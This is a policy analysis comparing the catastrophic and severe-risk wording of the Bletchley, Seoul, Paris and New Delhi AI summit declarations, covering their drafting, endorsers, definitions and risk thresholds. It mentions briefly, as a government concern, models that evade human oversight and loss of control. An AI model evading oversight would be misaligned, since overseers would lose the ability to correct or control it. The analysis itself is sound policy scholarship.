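# Catastrophic-harm language in international AI declarations: Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

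## The four summits and the texts they produced

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments met at four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At each summit, a large group of them endorsed a joint text. These texts are not legally binding, but they show how much danger a wide range of governments, at times including both the United States and China, were willing to see in AI. At Bletchley, the governments wrote of a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. At Seoul, their ministers wrote of "severe risks". The Paris and New Delhi texts contain neither phrase.

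The texts came out of summits with different hosts, agendas and guests, and any of these differences can cause a phrase to be dropped. It therefore helps to know about the meetings before comparing the texts for a trend.

### Four meetings, four agendas

The United Kingdom convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published by the UK government, gives the purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models of the day). The UK government had set five objectives beforehand. Four concerned danger: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for working on them internationally, safety measures for individual companies, and joint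 research on testing and standards. The fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good. The countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day.

The host alone writes the Chair's Summary to report what participants discussed, and the other governments do not endorse it as they do the Declaration. It therefore contains bolder ideas, for example that developers might have to prove a model is safe before releasing it.

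The Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The summit produced three government texts and a set of company promises, although the UK government had announced it at Bletchley as a "mini virtual summit". *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) reprints the government texts in full. On 21 May, leaders endorsed the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, which covers cooperation in the science of AI safety. Ministers from a wider group of countries endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", and the ministers organised their statement under those three headings.

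On 21 May, the British and Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by companies. Sixteen companies agreed to them at the outset. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists nine as American, two as Korean, two as Emirati, and one each from Canada, France and China. The UK government added further organisations to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

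France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the Council of the EU (where the governments of the member states meet), describes the summit as broader in scope than the two earlier summits, with five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse the Paris Statement.

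India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The declaration gives the dates as 18 and 19 February 2026, though the wider event lasted five days. Its themes were seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth with social good. Companies again made their own promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these cover publishing anonymised data on how people use AI and testing models in underrepresented languages.

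Safety was the subject of four of the five objectives at Bletchley and one of the three priorities in Seoul. In Paris "trust in AI" was one of five topics, and in New Delhi trustworthiness was one of seven pillars. People drafting a text about jobs, energy and access have less reason to mention catastrophe than people drafting one about safety. The absence of the word from the later texts is therefore weaker evidence of a changed view of the danger than it would be if all four summits had shared one subject. But governments also chose the agendas, so the change of subject may itself reflect a changed view.

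### Who endorsed which text

For Bletchley and Seoul the numbers are stable. For Paris and New Delhi published counts differ, mostly for dull reasons.

On the day the Paris summit closed, The Brussels Times reported 58 signatory countries in *Paris Summit* (2025). The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) also listed 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 numbered entries. It includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which leaves 57 countries. The other fifteen entries are organisations, including UNESCO, several advocacy groups and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The "over 100 countries" in the Statement's first line refers to attendance, not signatures.

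The number of countries and organisations backing the New Delhi declaration grew after its release on 21 February. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gave 86 countries and two international organisations that day. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) from the Indian news agency IANS. The copy in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between those two counts.

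| Summit and host | Text and date | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 (UK) | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 |
| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 (Republic of Korea and UK) | Seoul Declaration, with the Seoul Statement of Intent as its annex, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU |
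| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first; more by 7 February 2025 (UK government) |
| | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 (France and India) | Paris Statement, 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025); 73 numbered entries including organisations (Élysée, 11 February 2025) |
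| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 18–19 February 2026 (India) | New Delhi Declaration, published 21 February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026; 91 by 24 February (IANS) |
| | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026 | AI companies from India and abroad |

The ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten, with the EU, had already met AI companies on the last day of the Bletchley summit to discuss testing, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) shows.

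The ministers' list at Seoul is closer to Bletchley's, but not identical. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the latter. The lists give no reasons, and a missing name may not mean an objection. The host at Bletchley headed its list as the countries "represented", so a country may be missing only because it was not represented. Ireland also belongs to the EU, which endorsed the statement as a body. China's missing endorsement matters most for what follows, because the ministers, unlike the leaders, spelled out what they meant by severe risks. One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, did agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

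Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 endorsed the Paris Statement. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye did not. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the New Delhi text, and the embassy's list of endorsers includes all of the original 28 except Nigeria and Türkiye. It also includes Russia and Iran, which had endorsed none of the earlier texts.

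Eighteen countries, including France, Germany, India, Japan and the Republic of Korea, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Ministerial Statement, the Paris Statement and the New Delhi Declaration, as did the EU. New Zealand is a nineteenth if its late accession to Bletchley counts. Most of the countries that had once agreed to speak of catastrophe therefore went on to endorse texts without the word, so the wording did not change because all of them had left. But they were now a minority in a much larger group, and the lists of endorsements don't show what wording any government wanted.

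### Frontier AI, and civil uses only

The Bletchley Declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm is about frontier AI, so the scope of the warning depends on how that term is defined. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it in two parts. The first covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that could perform many kinds of task, including foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The second covers "relevant specific narrow AI", which does one kind of job, such as designing proteins, and has capabilities that cause harm. In both cases the capabilities must "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

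The companies at Seoul used a tighter definition of frontier AI than the governments at Bletchley. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, again covers highly capable general-purpose models, or systems built on them, at or beyond the level of the most advanced ones, but omits narrow AI. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, so a specialised biological design tool could fall within the governments' concerns at Bletchley but outside the companies' commitments at Seoul, however dangerous it was.

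Neither definition contains a number, such as an amount of computing power or a test score. Both compare a model with other models, but the date of the comparison is not quite clear. If "today" in the Bletchley text means November 2023, many later models count as frontier AI, including some that are now unremarkable. If "today" means whenever the text is read, a model stops counting as soon as its rivals overtake it. The second reading fits ordinary usage better, but it has the odd result that a model can fall outside the definition while remaining just as capable of harm.

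The leaders' and ministers' texts from Seoul use the term without defining it. The Paris Statement and the New Delhi Declaration do not use it, though it appears in the title of the companies' commitments made at New Delhi.

The summit texts do not cover military AI, so a government could endorse all of them without accepting anything about how its own armed forces use AI. A footnote to the Paris Statement limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only" and describes this as the approach of previous summits. That description is fair, but the earlier limits were less explicit. The Bletchley Declaration has no such clause, and the Chair's Summary notes only that military use was not the main subject on either day. At Seoul, ministers recognised a role for themselves in managing risks from "commercially or publicly available" frontier AI. The New Delhi Declaration has neither a scope clause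 nor a passage on military use.

### How a draft becomes a summit text

The host decides which documents to produce, sends drafts to the invited governments and collects their comments. Most of this happens out of public view. The EU is a partial exception because the European Commission, its executive arm, needs the member states' consent before it can endorse a text for the Union, and getting that consent produces dated papers.

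The wording of the Bletchley Declaration was settled before the summit began. In its *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023), the Council of the EU asked member states to approve the text and to "answer YES or NO" by 17:00 on 30 October. They could also attach statements. Two days before the Declaration appeared, the Council reported in *End of written procedure* (2023) that all had voted in favour.

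The timetable for Seoul was tighter. According to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), the organisers did not tell the Commission until a late stage which documents they wanted endorsed. Member states discussed drafts on 8 May 2024 and sent written comments, and revised versions were ready on 13 May, eight days before the summit. The note allowed final changes that did not affect the substance of the EU's positions.

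Preparations for Paris took longer. A working group on AI governance, which included 29 states as well as companies and civil society bodies, met for seven months, its co-chairs Singh and Verdier wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. EU member states discussed drafts of the Paris Statement on three days in January 2025, and the Commission submitted a final version on 4 February. The Council of the EU recorded in *End of written procedure* (2025) that all member states voted for it two days later, though Italy reserved its position on joining one of the initiatives.

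Even then the text was not final. The Council of the EU's version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, still has "XX countries" in its first line. It also says that the participants "have worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, apparently a reference to the working group's task. The Élysée's version of 11 February drops that sentence, and the participants merely take note of discussions in international forums. The change is small, but it shows that somebody could still get a claim weakened in the last four days.

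The wording of the New Delhi declaration barely changed in the final days, although its release was delayed. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of 10 February, differs from the adopted text only in grammar, spelling and its use of "A", "B" and "C" as placeholders for the endorsing countries. Nolan reported that people at the summit had expected the declaration on the Friday but that it came out late on the Saturday.

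A government that dislikes a phrase can object while the draft is circulating. Once the draft is final, it can only endorse the whole text or stay out. Endorsement is good evidence that a government could accept every sentence of a summit text, but much weaker evidence that it would have written any particular sentence itself. This applies both to the word "catastrophic" and to its absence from later texts.

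## "Serious, even catastrophic, harm": the Bletchley sentence

The Bletchley Declaration warns of catastrophe in a single sentence in its fourth paragraph. Just before it, the governments define frontier AI and name the fields that worry them most, including cybersecurity and biotechnology. Then, in the version the UK government published, they write: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The rest of the sentence attributes this harm to "the most significant capabilities of these AI models".

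### The sentence phrase by phrase

"There is potential for" expresses a possibility without specifying how likely it is. A government that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten can endorse these words, and so can one that puts it at one in a million. The sentence also gives no time frame. In the next sentence, the governments describe understanding the risks and the ways to address them as "urgent", but that work could be urgent even if the danger were decades off. The warning is phrased as a statement of fact, without the "we affirm" or "we resolve" that the governments use elsewhere in the Declaration to take positions and make promises.

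It is not so unusual to warn of a harm without giving its probability. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, used the term "ultra hazardous" for activities that people rarely expect to cause harm, but whose harm could be grave if it occurred. Its examples came from the nuclear field and outer space. However, the Commission attached duties of prevention to hazardous activities, while the Bletchley sentence creates none.

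In "serious, even catastrophic", the word "even" marks catastrophic harm as the extreme case. The governments accept both levels of harm as possible, but they don't give a number of deaths or a sum of money at which serious harm becomes catastrophic.

The British government did have such numbers for domestic emergencies. The House of Lords committee report *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) takes them from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies that could hit the country. On that scale, a catastrophic event causes more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or economic damage in the tens of billions of pounds. One level down, a "significant" event causes 201 to 1,000 deaths. But these thresholds were designed for the UK. In a Lords debate on the report, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications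 and Digital Committee Report)*, a speaker put the threshold at about 1,000 deaths in the UK. Singapore, with six million people, and India, with 1.4 billion, both endorsed the Bletchley sentence, and 1,000 deaths would be a proportionally far greater loss for Singapore.

The phrase "either deliberate or unintentional" covers every harm, but it matters because it explicitly includes unintentional harm. On any natural reading, a government could not agree with the sentence if it accepted that terrorists could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe but denied that one could happen by accident.

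The main limits come at the end of the sentence. The harm has to stem from "these AI models", which means frontier AI as the Declaration defines it, so older and weaker models fall outside. It also has to stem from their "most significant capabilities". "Significant" is neutral here, since a model's most significant capability may be one that people mostly want it to have, such as writing software or designing proteins. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the first day, reports that participants at one of the summit's roundtables thought the same properties create both AI's benefits and its risks.

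The governments also do not mention human extinction, describe the harm as permanent or irreversible, or name a victim. They could easily have done so. Five months earlier, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had endorsed a one-sentence statement on "the risk of extinction from A.I." (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). In September 2024 a group of scientists warned of "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", according to Portside. More than 2,000 people later signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence that referred to "potential human extinction", according to The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

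Unlike such statements, whose individual signatories speak only for themselves, the Bletchley text needed the consent of 28 countries and the EU. But the British government, which hosted the summit, had used stronger language before. Its statement on Sunak's meeting with the heads of AI companies lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI* reproduces the statement.

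### Changes since the October draft

Two weeks before the summit, Bloomberg obtained a draft of the Declaration dated 16 October 2023. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted long passages from it in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* and reported that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, carried many of the same passages. The final text differs from the quoted passages in at least six ways that affect how dangerous AI sounds.

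| Draft of 16 October 2023 | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No weaker, perhaps stronger |
| "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" | Milder in tone, no narrower in scope |
| "potentially dangerous" capabilities | "potentially harmful" systems and capabilities | Somewhat weaker |
| The "most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" them | Weaker |
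| Capabilities "not fully understood" | Adds "and are therefore hard to predict" | Slightly stronger |
| AI "must be" developed responsibly | AI "should be" developed responsibly | Weaker |

The final text also lacks a clause from the draft about AI systems that seek influence.

The change from "significant" to "serious" is the hardest to judge. In everyday English "serious" is probably the stronger word for harm, because a significant effect may be merely noticeable. Legal usage does not settle the matter. The International Law Commission described "grave" harm as "more than significant, serious or substantial", which puts both words below "grave" without ranking one above the other. The draft may also have been more exact than it looks. "Significant" and "catastrophic" are the names of the top two levels in the British register, and the British government was the host. If its officials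 had the register in mind, "significant, even catastrophic" meant something like "hundreds of deaths, even thousands", and the new adjective removed the reference to the register. Nothing in the reports of the draft confirms this. The change may also have been stylistic, because once the capabilities had become "significant", the sentence would have used the word twice.

In the same sentence, "significant" replaced "dangerous", which softens the tone. Endorsing the draft meant calling some AI capabilities dangerous in themselves. A government that endorses the final text can hold that the capabilities are good and that only their misuse or failure does harm. But the claim did not become narrower, because the final text attributes the potential for catastrophe to the most important capabilities, including some that look entirely useful, rather than only to those that deserve to be called dangerous.

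The switch from "potentially dangerous" to "potentially harmful" affects the passages on developers' duties to the public, namely a strong responsibility for safety and some openness about their plans. The new wording makes these passages sound less grave, because people use "dangerous" for things that can injure or kill, while "harmful" also covers smaller harms such as a leak of personal data. On a strictly literal reading, "harmful" could be the stronger word, since danger is already the possibility of harm and "potentially dangerous" therefore hedges twice.

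The host government still used the old word in its own publicity. On the day the Declaration came out, the UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) paraphrased the passage on developers with the phrase "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities". Neither document shows who wanted the change. Another government may have asked for "harmful" while the British still preferred "dangerous", or the press office may have been working from an old draft.

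In the last rows of the table, "arise" became "may arise" and "must" became "should". These two edits are ordinary diplomatic caution, and they make the surrounding passages more tentative. The phrase that Sunak's government had pressed for, "even catastrophic, harm", was unchanged after the two weeks of negotiation.

### Catastrophic, existential and serious harm

Much of the argument about the Bletchley sentence arises because people often use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. The terms differ in how much is lost and whether anyone can recover it.

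Extinction means that every human being dies. An existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also any outcome in which people survive and permanently lose the chance of a good future, for example under a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A catastrophe in the ordinary sense is a very large disaster from which the world may recover. Serious harm can be smaller still, down to an injury that ruins one person's life.

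Existential catastrophes are therefore a very small subset of catastrophes. The threshold for a catastrophic event in the British register is 1,000 deaths, while extinction would kill about eight billion people, some eight million times as many. The House of Lords committee treated existential risk as a separate category, outside the register's table.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari distinguished catastrophic from existential harm in remarks to The Guardian, reported in BusinessLIVE's *The world awakes to dangers of AI* (2023). He thought AI could cause a financial crisis with "catastrophic" consequences. He reserved "existential threat" for the combined effect of many dangerous scenarios, each fairly improbable, on the survival of civilisation.

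A government can also worry about catastrophe without worrying about extinction. Decision Marketing's *Govt's AI apocalypse fears 'put UK tech goldrush at risk'* reports that the Lords committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated but did not rule out catastrophic risks. A government with that opinion could sincerely endorse the Bletchley sentence. So could one that feared extinction, because extinction would be catastrophic harm. The sentence is true if even one kind of catastrophe is possible, so endorsing it shows only that a government accepts that possibility.

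### Four test cases

An engineered pandemic fits the sentence best. The governments name biotechnology, a pandemic could kill millions, and the sentence covers both deliberate release and accidental escape from a laboratory. Any doubt is about whether the pandemic would count as "stemming from" a model's capabilities. According to the UK government's roundtable summaries, the best models of late 2023 made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out attacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The sentence applies if the attackers could not have made the pathogen without the model, but it would be hard to attribute the pandemic to the model's capabilities if it only saved them some reading. The same test applies to the most advanced biological design tools, which can also count as frontier AI at Bletchley.

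Suppose that a national power grid fails for several weeks. The Declaration does not mention infrastructure, but cybersecurity is among its chief concerns, so it covers a blackout that attackers cause with the help of a frontier model. It also covers an accidental blackout if a frontier model was running part of the grid and made a mistake. The UK government's Chair's Summary of the summit records a suggestion that AI in critical infrastructure should have "an infallible off-switch".

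Whether the harm is catastrophic depends on how long the blackout lasts and who loses power. Weeks without electricity would disrupt hospitals and water supplies, and the cost alone could pass the register's threshold. The harm could qualify even though the country would recover, because the governments did not require it to be permanent. The Bletchley sentence would not cover a blackout that began with a fault in ordinary control software, regardless of the death toll.

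Election disinformation is harder to classify. The governments say they are "especially concerned" about cases where frontier AI "may amplify risks such as disinformation". They therefore recognise it as a danger, but "amplify" is a weaker link than "stemming from", which is the only link used in the next sentence, on catastrophe. The Declaration does not mention elections or democracy. The best argument for counting an election disinformation campaign is its scale. A witness told the House of Lords committee that a private individual could now spend $1,000 to produce material comparable to a 2016 Russian campaign that had cost at least $10 million. The committee's reasonable worst case was interference that undermined confidence in a national election and led to a long dispute about the result.

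That would be serious harm by most people's standards. It would be catastrophic only to those who count damage to institutions, since a disputed election may cause few deaths and little financial loss. And if the campaigner used a cheap, outdated model, the harm would not come from frontier AI. On balance, the Bletchley sentence covers election disinformation as a possible serious harm, but "catastrophic" fits only an extreme case, such as one that ends in civil war.

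The fourth case develops without any single disaster, as people hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide faster and better. Eventually institutions no longer work without them, and nobody can take the decisions back. The House of Lords committee listed this "gradual over-reliance" separately from loss of control, where a machine pursues goals of its own. The Bletchley governments mention only "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", although in a case of over-reliance each system may be doing exactly what its users intend.

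Two phrases nevertheless favour including the slow loss of influence. It would be "unintentional", and it would stem from the systems' "most significant capabilities", since people would not defer to systems that performed badly. But most readers take a catastrophe to be an event, and this loss would be hard to date. It would be so bad because it might be permanent, and the sentence does not mention permanence. The sentence can be read to include it, but a government that endorsed the sentence with only pandemics and cyberattacks in mind could fairly object.

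### The argument over which harms to put first

Sunak wanted the governments to label AI as capable of catastrophe. According to Milligan and Deutsch, he pressed for this as part of a common international approach led by Britain. He had also argued in a speech on 26 October, according to the UK government's Chair's Summary, that work on the frontier was vital and should go together with action on immediate risks. But time at a summit is limited, and the emphasis on catastrophe made some people suspicious. The House of Lords committee later noted that some organisations might have an interest in emphasising the risk or in playing it down.

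On 1 November, the day the governments published the Declaration, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She began with the large dangers: cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed bioweapons "that could endanger the lives of millions". She accepted that people call these existential threats because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity". This treated two sizes of disaster as one, since a weapon that kills millions would leave billions alive.

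She then argued that "existential" also applied to harms AI was already causing. She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm removes him from his healthcare plan, for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, for a family when biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison, and for democracy when people can no longer tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

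This is a good argument, because the harms on her list were already happening, and a policy limited to possible catastrophes would leave actual victims without help. She did not need to belittle the larger dangers to make it, and she instead said that they "demand global action" and announced an American institute for AI safety in the same speech.

Harris first uses "existential" for a threat to the existence of humanity, then for something that overturns a person's life. If both count, the term no longer helps a government tell which dangers call for emergency planning and which call for a right of appeal. Harris could have reached her conclusion without the word, because a wrongful imprisonment is a grave injustice to one man and deserves action whether or not anyone calls it existential.

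Sunak told Harris that afternoon that the speech was "incredibly significant" (*Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister*, Harris, 2023), but he was hosting her in Downing Street and was unlikely to criticise it. The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) dismissed the speech as "14 minutes of waffle".

Harris's speech and the Bletchley sentence don't contradict each other, because the governments had avoided the word "existential" and had also addressed the kind of harm she described. The Declaration's third paragraph, on risks in daily life, lists fairness, bias and privacy among the matters that need attention, and the governments call all of these "critically important". The Declaration therefore covers Harris's full spectrum, but it uses the language of catastrophe only for frontier AI, in the following paragraph.

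Participants at the summit had the same disagreement, and the published record of their discussions did use the word "existential". In the UK government's roundtable summaries of 1 November, the group on loss of control held that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. The group on AI in society, like Harris, applied the word to existing systems, and called their risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The next day, the UK government published its Chair's Summary, which weakened this claim to a suggestion that such risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat to democracy", with "urgent" in place of "existential". The Chair's Summary also records that participants held a range of views on which risks should come first.

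### "To humanity": how the press reported the sentence

The most influential misreading appeared within a day. Stacey and Milmo (2023), in *World powers sign joint declaration warning AI poses 'catastrophic' risk*, reported in The Guardian that the UK, the US, the EU and China had all agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The word "humanity" does not occur in the Declaration. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) adopted the phrase almost word for word, and RBC-Ukraine's *'Catastrophic danger': UK, China, U.S. and EU sign declaration on AI* (2023) repeated it, citing The Guardian.

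The addition changes the claim, because a risk to humanity is a risk to everyone. Many readers will take "catastrophic risk to humanity" to mean extinction or something close to it. A power cut in one country could satisfy the Bletchley sentence, but nobody would call it a catastrophe for humanity. The reporters' wording has some support, because the governments also wrote that many risks from AI are "inherently international in nature". But a risk can cross borders without threatening everyone.

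Other reports stayed closer to the text. The New York Times changed a blander headline to *Global Leaders Warn A.I. Could Cause 'Catastrophic' Harm* (2023) about two hours after running the story, according to the record of edits. The new headline is still accurate, since "could cause" means much the same as "there is potential for". Tech Brew's *Dozens of countries vow to share notes on AI* (2023) reported that AI can cause catastrophic harm "if not managed correctly", a condition the outlet added. The governments did not promise that correct management would remove the danger.

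*The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* (Meyer, 2023), published in Fortune, quoted the phrase correctly and called the Declaration a snapshot of how the governments understood the promises and risks of AI, with few firm commitments. Meyer also reported that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a separate statement on AI's "existential risk to humanity", but noted that this was not China's official position. The Chinese government had endorsed "catastrophic harm", and the difference shows how much "to humanity" adds. A reader who starts from The Guardian's version would credit China and 27 other governments with a stronger warning than they gave, and would then overestimate how much the language weakened at later summits.

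## "Severe risks": the term the ministers adopted at Seoul

The word "catastrophic", used at Bletchley, does not appear in the Seoul Declaration, which the leaders endorsed six months later, on 21 May 2024, or in its annex. Neither text contains "severe" either. In the copy that the Australian government published, the leaders refer to a "broad range of risks" without ranking any danger above another. They come closest to the Bletchley warning when they recognise the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, and note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which do use the word "severe" for the risks they address.

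Their ministers used the term the next day in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). "Severe" occurs eight times in the statement, always in the part on safety or in the plans at the end. "Catastrophic" does not occur, and "disasters" appears once, in the part on inclusivity, as something AI may help protect people from. The ministers begin the safety part by calling it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", almost the phrase Harris had used in London, and then single out the severe risks for special treatment.

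### Paragraphs 1.2, 1.3 and W3

In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognise their role in setting up frameworks, each in their own jurisdiction, to manage the risks of frontier AI. They also see an "increasing role" for themselves in promoting external evaluations, in which someone other than the developer tests a model, where the model "could pose severe risks". The term therefore identifies the models that outsiders should test, a practical use that "catastrophic harm" did not have at Bletchley.

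The ministers also acknowledge a role in "identifying thresholds" at which the risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". Governments would share this work with companies, civil society, academia and "the international community". A threshold is a line set in advance. A mitigation is anything that lowers the risk, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions or protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

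The statement then lists what an assessment may consider: what the model can do and tends to do, how well its safeguards withstand attack, how people may use or misuse it, how many people it reaches, and what larger system it is part of. The list includes safeguards, although the threshold leaves mitigations out. These are consistent if an assessor assesses the model twice, once for the danger it would pose without safeguards and once for the danger that remains with them.

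In paragraph 1.3, on finding these models, the ministers write that assessment "may involve defining and measuring" capabilities that could pose severe risks, "in context and without appropriate mitigations". Their first example is help with chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 1.4 adds models that evade human oversight.

Near the end of the statement, in paragraph W3, the ministers set out plans to identify thresholds for the level of risk and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. These are different tasks. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk threshold as a limit on the probability and severity of harm, while a capability threshold concerns what a model can do and which mitigations would be adequate. "At most one chance in a million per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people" would be a risk threshold.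 "The model can guide an untrained person through making a known toxin" would be the core of a capability threshold. It is much easier to test a model against a capability threshold, but only a risk threshold shows how much danger the public faces.

### How a severe risk differs from a catastrophic harm

The ministers at Seoul used "severe risks" to mean a danger that exists before anyone is hurt, and they tied it to what a model can do. The governments at Bletchley had described catastrophic harm to people, an outcome that is just as bad whichever safeguards failed beforehand.

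The ministers did not define "severe" or "risk". Schuett and colleagues follow EU law and American guidance in treating risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If the ministers used "risk" in this sense, a severe risk could be a high chance of a fairly bad event or a low chance of a terrible one.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 200 people a year want to carry out a chemical attack and ask a model for help. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding alone and a 1 in 1,000 chance with the model's full help. A successful attack kills 500 people on average. Suppose also that governments call a risk severe if a model adds at least ten expected deaths a year, where "expected" means the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. The developer then adds safeguards that stop 95 per cent of these people from getting any help.

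| Invented example | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People who get the model's help in a year | 200 | 10 |
| Attacks the model adds in a year, on average | 0.18 | 0.009 |
| Deaths in one attack | 500 | 500 |
| Expected deaths the model adds in a year | 90 | 4.5 |

Safeguards reduce the model's risk from nine times the threshold to less than half of it. Its underlying capability has not changed, and a successful attack would still kill 500 people. Under the wording of paragraph 1.3, the model still has a capability that could pose a severe risk, because that judgement leaves out mitigations. The remaining risk may be acceptable, but the ministers left others to decide how low it would have to be. The companies at Seoul promised to set their own thresholds.

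Safeguards can fail, which is a reason to judge a model without them even though no responsible developer would release it that way. If this model's safeguards stopped 85 per cent of attackers instead of 95, the model would add 13.5 expected deaths and be over the threshold again. If someone stole the weights and published them, anyone could run the model without the developer's filters, and the figure could return to 90. A regulator who had seen only the 4.5 figure might not think to check either possibility.

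The example also shows that a risk can be severe without being catastrophic, or the reverse. An attack with 500 deaths would be "significant" in the British risk register, one level below "catastrophic", so this model poses a severe risk of a harm that the British government would not call catastrophic. Another model might add one chance in a million per year of a pandemic that kills a million people. The pandemic would be a catastrophe by any standard, but the model would add only one expected death a year, well below the invented threshold. Many people would find this result absurd and want a separate, stricter limit for very large disasters. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed favoured different risk thresholds for different types of harm.

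A more basic objection to tying severe risks to capabilities is that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Harm also depends on who wants to use the capability and how vulnerable their targets are. If only two people a year wanted to carry out a chemical attack, instead of 200, the unprotected model in the example would add 0.9 expected deaths and pose no severe risk.

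The ministers' phrase "in context" allows for this. Under paragraph 1.2, the context includes how people may misuse a model and how many people it reaches. A developer can test a capability in-house but can't easily know the number of would-be attackers, so it is always tempting to measure the capability and treat the result as the risk.

### Chemical and biological weapons, and what is missing

The ministers' first example of a severe risk is a model's potential capability "to meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery. This can include help given long before an attack, such as explaining how to buy a restricted chemical without attracting attention.

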